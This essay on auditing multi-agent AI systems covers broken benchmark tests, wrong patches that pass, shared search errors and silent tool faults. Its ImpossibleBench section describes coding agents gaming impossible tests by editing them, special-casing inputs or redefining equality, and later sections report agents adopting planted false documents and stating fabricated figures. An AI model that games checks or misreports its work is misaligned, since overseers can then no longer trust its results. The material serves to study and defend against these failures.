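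The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if the 362 that OpenAI did not choose have no such flaws. Choosing problems that a model often failed is also a poor way to find tests that are too weak, since weak tests let incorrect attempts pass.

OpenAI's February post recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these tasks in their working environments, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks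 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit sorts the flaws into four main kinds, which affect the formula differently:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the prompt does not specify | Lowers a |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out requirements that the tests enforce | Lowers a |
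| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested feature | Raises b |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers p or a |

The engineers and the agents differed most over low coverage, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

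Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best models already passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too weak, and others from agents that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. An operator therefore cannot find the highest possible score by subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%.

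Both audits cover benchmarks, and a company's own tests may be better or worse, but the underlying cause could easily recur. The benchmarks judged every possible solution with tests that developers had written to check one particular change. A company does the same when it judges agents with tests from its own past changes.

### Wrong patches that pass

Several studies have looked for false passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agent systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

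They then used a language model to write new tests to expose differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix. The tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference does not prove an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. In one case, a sympy function wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the function then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

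*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more errors when it ran 11,041 passing patches from the same benchmark's 30 leading systems against strengthened tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The worked example above happens to use about the same error rate, one in five.

One of their cases is a clear common-cause failure. A task from the web framework Django involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of password. The root cause was the missing test, and the coupling factor was that the same suite checked every patch.

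Strengthened tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that, for 53 of the 500 problems, the tests required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 problems gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The 53 problems are 10.6% of the total, which is the share of problems with an overly strict test. Yu and colleagues call this the false-rejection rate, but the share of correct patches that those tests would reject could be higher or lower.

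The result also depends on how thorough the audit is. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A low count of false passes may therefore mean that the suite is good or that the audit was weak.

Patches can also fall short in ways that no test measures. METR, an AI evaluation group, estimated in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. Maintainers consider more than whether code behaves correctly, so the estimate doesn't measure how often incorrect patches pass the tests. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

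Weak tests can keep agents from improving their work as well as let errors through. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had to reproduce a program called delta. After six hours its output matched all 34 supplied examples exactly, which left it with no external feedback on its remaining errors. It worked for 14 more hours, mostly on cases it had generated itself, and still failed 235 of 949 hidden tests. A separate run with several agents passed 143 of those 235 tests in 4.3 hours, so many of the missing features were achievable.

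### Tests that agents write

A new task often has no tests, so an agent writes them. If each agent writes its own, a bad test misleads only that agent, but systems often use one generated suite to score every attempt. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such suites accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. The researchers had agents write tests for 619 programming tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches by other agents. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, after removing tasks whose official tests seemed weak or too specific.

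The table puts three of their results into the formula, with p again at 0.3.

| Tests written by | Correct patches accepted (a) | Wrong patches not rejected (b) | Passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 11.4% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 14.1% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 25.9% | 56% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the figures for b are upper limits that include runs with no clear verdict, and all the rates are averages over tasks that differ widely. Even so, the suite that caught the most wrong patches also rejected half of the correct ones. With only a few attempts per task, that could easily leave the system with no patch to return.

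Even the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on only 9.2% of tasks when its test suite had to reproduce the original problem, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. When the tests only had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, the figure was 59.3%.

Some of these errors come from unclear descriptions. In a task from the web server Caddy, the generated test did not check the order of network addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error message for an empty setting, which they do not. Because the description mentioned neither point, Lu and colleagues note, someone has to go back to the requirements before deciding which test is wrong.

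### Tests that contradict the specification

When a test is wrong, an agent that can see it has to choose between following the instructions and passing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents choose to pass. It took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. In some tasks it altered one expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and in others it added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass was a violation.

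Agents often passed the larger software tasks. The most capable model tested passed 76% of the tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed a much smaller share of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected answer, changed what "equal" meant in the program, or counted how often the test had called a function to answer differently the second time. These were 2025 models, and the rates for current ones may be very different.

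Parallel attempts make this worse because the system keeps whatever passes. If each of five agents has a 20% chance of gaming an impossible test, at least one will do so 67% of the time. The system will then return that agent's patch, because the agents that followed the specification will all have failed.

Zhong and colleagues tested several defences. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from using other tricks. Giving agents a way to stop and report a faulty task cut one model's violation rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on another model. Letting agents report faulty tasks also helps find shared faults, because one agent's report can expose a bad test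 that affects them all.

A developer can combine these approaches by letting agents see some tests and keeping others for the final decision. Wu and colleagues treat the difference between these two kinds of test as central to judging a patch. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct if the agent or the selection process has already used that test.

### How to audit a suite

An audit can start by running the tests for the new behaviour on the unchanged code, where they should fail, and on a known good solution, where they should pass. Running each version several times will show whether any test gives different results by chance. The operator should also check that every test ran, because a program can report success after skipping some of them. Wu and colleagues recount a case from early research on automatic repair in which a repair program was fixing the PHP interpreter,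 and the test setup used the repaired interpreter to help judge the interpreter's own tests.

The known good solution is only one way to solve the task, so the next step is to run several valid variants with different names, structures and error messages. These variants give an estimate of a. A single variant without `get_annotation` would have exposed the pylint fault. Such variation is normal. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program. Even if all 30 variants in a sample pass, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 10%.

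To estimate b, the operator plants bugs and counts how many the suite misses. The bugs should be realistic, as with injected document errors. Yu and colleagues analysed 100 falsely passing patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem, while simple slips such as off-by-one errors were rare. They therefore asked a language model for patches that looked reasonable and passed the existing tests but were subtly wrong, and then wrote tests to catch them. This worked better than writing tests to reach every relevant line of code. Their first round of new tests exposed false passes on 190 of the 500 problems, tests for unreached lines raised this to 198, and tests based on planted bugs raised it to 251.

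Suppose the suite misses 5 of 50 planted bugs. The best estimate of b is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With p at 0.3 and a at 0.95, the share of passing patches that are correct could be anywhere from 65% to 93%. The operator should also run any new tests that come out of the audit on the valid variants, to avoid overly strict tests like those Yu and colleagues found among their own additions.

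Comparing the agents' attempts with one another can reveal gaps that nobody thought to test. If two passing patches give different results on the same new input, at least one is wrong or the description permits both. The choice of inputs matters. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Alibaba (2026) had a model write 64 programs for each competition problem, then chose the program whose outputs most often agreed with the others. On one benchmark, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than 64 random inputs. They then trained an agent to look for inputs on which two programs differ, and its inputs also did much better than random ones. Choosing by agreement can pick a wrong program if many share the same mistake, so for an audit it is safer to treat the disagreements as cases to investigate.

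*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted, to find errors that its official tests had missed. Coding agents saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote difficult new inputs. Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected output, slow but simple programs resolved disagreements, and a separate program checked that each input obeyed the problem's rules. One agent's inputs exposed 589 wrong programs, and five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4% of the total.

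Many of the audit's initial findings were false positives. For the agent that found 589 wrong programs, the researchers withdrew another 125 findings because the eight reference solutions disagreed with most accepted programs. Almost all of these came from a single problem, so the audit itself had a shared fault. Across the five agents, the researchers also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the rules did not allow. Without this check on inputs, most of the programs the audit flagged would have been flagged wrongly.

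The operator should also review every task on which all attempts fail. There may not be many. Iyengar counted 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 systems had solved. The tests are more likely to be at fault if all the attempts stop at the same import error than if each gives a different wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues used a similar rule on MBPP+. They found 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main reason was a fault in how the extended tests compared very large numbers, and they removed those tasks from the study.

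Tasks on which every attempt passes also need some attention, because a test that is too weak produces no failures to investigate. Checking a random sample of passing patches against the requirements is slow, but it measures the share of passes that are correct without separate estimates of p, a and b. If the operator has saved the attempts, they can run a repaired suite on them without having the agents redo the tasks.

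## Checking the search results and documents that agents share

A bad document, or a search that returns the wrong one, misleads agents while they are still working, whereas a faulty test suite misjudges patches they have already written. A vote can then confirm the agents' mistake. In an example from *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho and colleagues, 2026), four runs of one agent had to find the NASA award that supported one researcher's work on a paper. Each run packed every detail of the question into a single search, so their queries were almost identical. All four found an award number that belonged to a different paper and gave it as their answer, so a majority vote would have unanimously chosen the wrong award.

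The documents may have contained no errors, because the number may well have been correct for the other paper. The search failed to return the right record, and no run checked which paper the number came from. An operator who looked only for errors in documents would have found nothing to fix.

### How much parallel searches overlap

Researchers usually measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If two agents each retrieve ten pages and five of those pages are the same, they have retrieved 15 distinct pages in total, so the similarity is 5/15, or one-third.

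Murali and colleagues compared the words in the first queries of four parallel runs and found that the similarity was typically about 0.8. On GAIA, the runs tended to use more similar queries and find more of the same documents on questions they all failed than on questions at least one got right. Difficulty could explain part of this, since a hard question may suggest only one obvious query. But success rates rose when the researchers started the runs with deliberately different queries, so the similarity itself probably causes some of the failures.

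The next step is from queries to passages. *TRACE* reports how much the retrieved passages overlapped between runs of six versions of an agent, and how much a vote among 16 runs helped:

| Model size and search training | Passage overlap | One run correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.36 | 24.6% | 38.1% |
| 7B, examples of successful searches | 0.56 | 36.6% | 46.0% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 44.0% | 45.1% |
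| 14B, none | 0.50 | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| 14B, examples of successful searches | 0.60 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 46.9% | 47.6% |

The agents that did best on a single run gained only about one point from 15 more runs. Overlap is only part of the explanation. More than a quarter of the untrained 7B model's runs ended without an answer or without any retrieved evidence, and a vote improves on such a model partly because it leaves out those runs.

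These agents answered short factual questions from a fixed collection, and the results can be very different for open-ended research on the web. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports typically shared only about two of them, a median similarity of just over 0.01. The organisations, products and other named things in the reports overlapped more, with a similarity of 0.12. The study covered only one prompt and one system, but *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) also found that about 70% of references changed between identical runs of the most consistent of three research tools.

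Two pages with different web addresses are not necessarily independent evidence, because they may carry the same news agency story or describe the same study. Comparing the text that agents read can also miss shared sources, because two agents may read different passages of the same document. *TRACE* examined a set of browsing runs and found that when two runs used the same document, they used different passages from it 74% of the time.

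### How often agents follow a wrong passage

A wrong passage shared by several agents leads to a joint error only if they rely on it. ClashEval, an early benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), tested conflicts between a model's internal knowledge and the text it is given. Models were more likely to follow the text when they had less confidence in their own answer.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, separated the two influences more cleanly by keeping each question fixed and changing only the accompanying knowledge graph, a set of facts stored as links between things. The graph could contain the right answer, a wrong answer, both, or neither. On questions that the models answered correctly without a graph, adding a graph with only a wrong answer cut accuracy to 8.2% for Qwen3.5-35B and 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

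Llama declined to answer in about two-thirds of these cases and gave a wrong answer in about 20%. The difference matters in a parallel system because three agents that repeat the same wrong answer don't alert the operator, as three that decline to answer would.

Research agents have more opportunity to check what they read, since they can keep searching. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using two open-source agent systems with three models each. The researchers added documents supporting a false conclusion to the search results for 100 research tasks. Without these documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

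Before the experiment, the researchers had five models, including the three that ran the agents, check each document, and kept only those that all five judged false. The result shows that a model can reject a document when asked to check it and still rely on it during a longer task.

Timing mattered much more than the position of the document in the results:

| When or where the document appeared | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
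|---|---|
| Before research began | 40.5% |
| During research | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote the report | 85.5% |
| Near the top of the search results | 66.2% |
| Near the bottom of the search results | 64.5% |

An agent may later find evidence against a document it reads early, but not against one it reads just before writing. Official-looking sources and documents styled as research papers also persuaded the agents more often than social media posts did, so an operator should not accept a document just because it looks authoritative.

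Agents that all answer from the same search results may do worse. In one test in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

Small errors can be more dangerous than absurd ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a wrong statement more often when it matches an answer they were already likely to give. Similarly, *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on what they had learned in training when a passage was less plausible. Both findings are reasons to use realistic errors in injection tests.

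### What shared reading does to a vote

Suppose an agent that reads a certain wrong page adopts its claim 55% of the time. How often a majority of three agents adopts the claim depends on how many of them read the page, and on whether they tend to read it on the same tasks:

| How the agents find the page | One agent adopts the claim | Majority adopts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each reads it on 90% of tasks, independently | 49.5% | 49.3% |
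| Each reads it on 30% of tasks, independently | 16.5% | 7.3% |
| All three read it on the same 30% of tasks | 16.5% | 17.2% |

Each agent's chances of reading the page and of believing it are the same in the last two rows. Voting removes more than half of the errors when the agents find the page independently, but it does slightly worse than one agent when they find it together, as agents with similar queries tend to. An operator therefore needs to measure both how often each agent reads a page and how often agents read the same page on the same task.

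### When passages disagree

Pham Van and Tran cite an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict one another. Stopping every agent run at the first contradiction would therefore be impractical, and agents need a way to decide how to proceed.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. When "Can't be answered" was an option, most models seldom chose it, though some larger ones gave it considerable probability. Llama-3.1-8B gave it 1.5%, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5-32B.

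A conflict between a passage and a model's memory is also hard to settle. Some methods measure how much a passage changes the model's answer and give the passage more weight when the change is larger. Pham Van and Tran found that this measure rose when the passage was wrong, but was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. The measure can therefore be used to detect a conflict, but not to decide which side to believe.

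They also prove that no fixed rule, such as always trusting the document, works best in every case. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, following the document scores +0.8 on average when documents are right 90% of the time, but −0.2 when they are right 40% of the time. The operator therefore needs the collection's error rate, which the random sample described earlier provides.

An agent also does better if, before answering, it notes what it already knows about the facts it was given. Pham Van and Tran had models write such notes on the graph for questions they could already answer alone. When the graph was wrong, the notes raised the share of correct answers from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The method cannot help with facts that a model never learned.

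### Several pages, one witness

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were not in the sample.

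The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
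| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note when the copies were identical, but without a note it believed every claim that appeared in three different wordings. These are older models, and the effect of copying varies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models substantially discount exact repetition. Reworded copies are harder to handle because they look like separate sources.

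A model can recognise that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers each. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two papers came from a new trial in all ten calls on each of three topics. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five calls on each topic. Telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four calls in five to none on each of two further topics, and it still gave credit to the separate trial. Repeated calls used the same input, so the evidence covers only a few topics.

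One of the topics was whether the drug erenumab reduces how often people with episodic migraine have attacks. Suppose five agents say it does and each cites one source. The papers in this table are real, while the news article and the health website are invented for the example:

| Agent | Citation | Evidence root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main paper on the STRIVE trial | STRIVE |
| 2 | Later analysis of STRIVE | STRIVE |
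| 3 | News article about the main STRIVE paper | STRIVE |
| 4 | Health website that reworded the news article | STRIVE |
| 5 | Main paper on the ARISE trial | ARISE |

The five citations have two evidence roots. With the numbers from Bara's example, where each source is right 70% of the time, five independent sources would make the claim 98.6% likely to be true, but two make it only 84.5% likely. A serious flaw in STRIVE would undermine four of the five votes, so the structural epistemic cut is 1 even though a second trial supports the claim.

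The agents should keep the extra STRIVE documents but not count them as further trials. A later analysis may add details, such as which patients benefited most, and several readings of the main paper help catch misreadings. The instruction to discount shared sources also needs testing, because *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that such an instruction can also reduce the weight given to evidence that is not a copy.

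Agents may mistake one another's work for independent confirmation. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that started from the same version of a program, added the same feature and got the same score. One of them filed its result as an independent confirmation.

### Four faults that need different checks

A wrong or missing statement can reach agents through several kinds of fault, and the repair depends on which one it is:

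| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the source | The current original is wrong | Correct or exclude the source, then find what copied it |
| Stale data | The current original is right, but the agents' copy is older | Refresh the copy and anything made from it |
| Ranking that hides the right page | The page is in the index but not in the results | Change the search or ranking |
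| Planted text | Someone added the text in order to mislead | Remove it and review who can add content |

Correcting a source does not correct every copy of it, or what models learned from it in training. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a test in which five models answered 59 questions, without documents, about official texts whose publishers had issued corrections. Of the answers that matched either the original or the corrected version, 45% matched the erroneous original. All five models gave the erroneous version on three questions. On one of these, they said that a test for plastics that touch food was optional, although the corrected EU regulation makes it mandatory.

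A model may also give an outdated fact even when it can produce the current one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), adding the date to the prompt recovered the current fact in 61–81% of such cases. The improvement would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers selected only cases in which they knew the model could produce the current fact.

Planted text differs from the other faults because whoever planted it may adapt to the checks. Coordinated sources can look independent if they don't copy each other, and Metales and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. An operator can limit who may add documents, keep a history of changes and treat retrieved text as information to assess, never as instructions. For a harmful or irreversible action, the operator can also require support from a source outside the collection.

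### A procedure for documents and indexes

Checking starts with a log of the passages that each agent received. A list of queries is not enough, because the same query can return different results. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending the same queries to Google twice at nearly the same time. On average, only 7.67 of the top ten snippets matched, and the results differed more after a week. The citations in a finished report are not enough either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 16.2% of the web addresses cited by two research agents did not work, and that 10.7% were fabricated.

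Next, the operator traces important statements to their origins. Software that compares wording can find reprints, but it misses most other copies. The detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. A second test, based on how many names in an article were new, separated these rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles derived from the same source. Quotations, unusual figures and identifiers such as trial numbers give further clues, and someone may still have to read the documents.

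Filtering can help even when the tracing is imperfect. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and gave the phi4 model only one report from each detected group of copies. Its acceptance rate for copied false claims fell from 57–67% to 9%, though it was still 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and ten for Llama 3.2.

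A date check covers when the information was true, when it was published and when the search service copied the page. An article published yesterday may repeat a figure from two years ago, so the publication date alone can be misleading. For facts that change, such as prices or software versions, the operator can set a maximum age and compare a sample of results with the live source.

To test the index, the operator sends it questions whose answers and source pages are already known, including some that changed recently. Suppose there are 100 questions with these results:

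| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| The right page is in the index | 96 |
| It appears in the top ten results | 80 |
| The agent receives the passage with the answer | 74 |
| The agent answers correctly | 70 |

The largest loss is 16 questions at the ranking stage, so improving the search would help more than improving the model. The next stage loses six questions, possibly because the agent did not open the page or the software cut the page off before the answer.

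The operator should also inspect the indexed text, because a page can be in the index without its contents. *CMASS* (2026) found that the largest groups of identical documents in one search collection were mostly page templates and failed extractions. The largest group appeared to be an empty panel from a research website. An index of millions of pages may contain many such pages, and every agent that needs the missing text will fail to find it.

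Finally, before anyone writes the final report, at least one agent should search outside the suspect collection for evidence against the leading answer. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of their agent systems: a prompt to verify evidence during research, and a second agent that checked the finished report. Without either defence, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, and with both, 15–62% did. For one model, using both worked slightly worse than using either alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same collection and found the false document again.

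Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for a new or obscure claim, because there may be no rebuttal to find. The search should also cover records that ought to exist if the claim is true, such as a trial registration or an official notice.

### Bad documents and missed good ones

When several agents read a bad document and give the same wrong answer, they might still have failed without it, because they never found a good document or did not use the one they had. An operator who finds the bad document in their logs may therefore be wrong to blame it.

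*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a design that can separate these possibilities. In one condition the agent searches as usual. In another, the researchers put the right page first in the results, but the agent still has to open it. A further condition guarantees that the agent receives the decisive passage. An operator can rerun a failed task in the same way:

- If placing the right page first fixes the answer, the search was probably at fault.
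- If only supplying the passage fixes it, the agent probably failed to open the page or to reach the relevant part.
- If neither fixes it, the agent had the evidence and failed to use it.

The operator should also rerun the task with only the suspect document removed. If the answer becomes correct, that document was misleading the agents. If the answer stays wrong, removing the document will not be enough to fix it. The operator should run each version several times. Supplying a passage directly also changes when the agent sees it, so any difference in the results may partly reflect timing.

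*HealthContradict* (2025) defines two rates that describe how a model uses documents. The first is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the model reads a wrong document. The second is the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after it reads a correct one. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents. If it gets 30 of those 60 wrong after reading wrong documents, the first rate is 50%. If it still gets 10 of the other 40 wrong after reading correct documents, the second is 25%. Making the agent more sceptical may lower the first rate but raise the second, so the operator needs to measure both.

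Good documents can reduce failures more than extra agents can. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that discussed questions before answering. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. In the same study, increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Agents also ignored tool results 2.8 times as often as expected after they had agreed too early, so a correct document may help little if it arrives after they have settled on an answer.

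## Checking shared tools, APIs and environments

An agent can get a wrong answer from correct data. Suppose it asks how many French customers cancelled last month, but the service that runs the query ignores the country and returns the worldwide count. The reply looks normal, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. Every other agent that makes the same request through the service gets the same wrong number.

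### How a tool call works

A tool call passes through several programs. The harness first gives the model each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and a parser in the harness reads it. A small program called a wrapper may convert the request into the form the service expects. The service checks the agent's credentials and computes a result, unless a cache already holds one. Tools that run locally, such as a test runner, use the programs in the agent's container instead. The harness then turns the result into text, often shortening it, and adds it to the model's input.

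Each part can have a silent fault or a loud one, which returns an error message.

| Part | Loud fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Interface description | Two tools have the same name, so the model provider rejects the request | The description misnames a filter, which the service then ignores |
| Parser | It rejects a malformed request | It treats the request as ordinary text, so the tool never runs |
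| Credentials | The service refuses access | The search covers only the records the agent may read |
| Service | It returns an error | It drops a condition or returns only some of the records |
| Cache | It does not respond | It returns last month's result |
| Container image | A program is missing | An old version of a program gives different results |
| Network | The request times out | An intermediate server returns an old copy of a page |
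| Output handling | The result is too long for the model | The harness cuts out the line that reports a failed test |

Many operators add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers bundle tools into a server for any agent to use. *Tool-space Interference* (Easterbrook and Payne) reports problems that Microsoft researchers found in 1,470 such servers. Some tools had identical names, which model providers reject. Others had similar names, such as "search" and "web_search", which can confuse an agent without causing an error. Some tools returned more than 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, too many for some models to read.

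The harness can also carry out a request wrongly or misreport the result. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to change one function call while the harness changes every matching one. The paper's harness rejects ambiguous edits. It also cuts the middle out of long outputs to keep the test results at the end.

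*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and traced most of the silent failures it confirmed to parts upstream of the agent. Agents misinterpreted results from only six of the tools, and these errors accounted for 10% to 33% of the confirmed failures with each of the six. The audit was not designed to find every failure, so these shares are only a rough guide.

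### Why silent faults defeat a vote

Silent faults are common in public APIs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 research APIs, and 11 answered at least one with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs the researchers could test with oversized requests, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

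Careful reading does not help an agent if the documentation is wrong. When researchers changed one filter name in the documentation for nine real APIs, agents gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time. Agents that read the same page will make the same mistake. The wrong name is the root cause, and the shared page is the coupling factor.

An agent that receives an error message can try another source or report that it has no answer, and the operator can count the missing answers. When a fault produces no error message, the agents return the same wrong number and appear to confirm one another. In a test with injected faults, Dip and colleagues found that seven open-weight models gave a wrong count 74% of the time on average. If three agents query the same faulty service and each independently has a 74% chance of reporting its false count, a majority will report it 83% of the time. With nine agents,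 the figure rises to 94%.

Organising the nine agents into teams barely helps. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a hierarchy in which three team leads each pass on the majority view of three workers. If each worker still had a 74% chance of reporting the false count, the hierarchy would report it 93% of the time.

### How often agents notice a wrong result

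*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected one fault into each of about 1,300 runs and used a language model to judge whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The silent fault altered a correct result, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. Most of the six models tested were from 2025.

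| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often reported problems when nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check every result made no difference. Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their plans more often but recovered at about the same rate.

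What the agent does next depends on the kind of fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. The table shows five of their nine faults:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
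| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data produced the most wrong answers for every agent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The agents rarely questioned such results. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call no more than once.

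Even an agent that knows about a problem may report the wrong result. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count records in a catalogue whose server sometimes misapplied the filters. They then compared several responses to a failed consistency check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None, because there was no check | 74.0% |
| The harness warned the agent | 70.1% |
| The harness warned the agent, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
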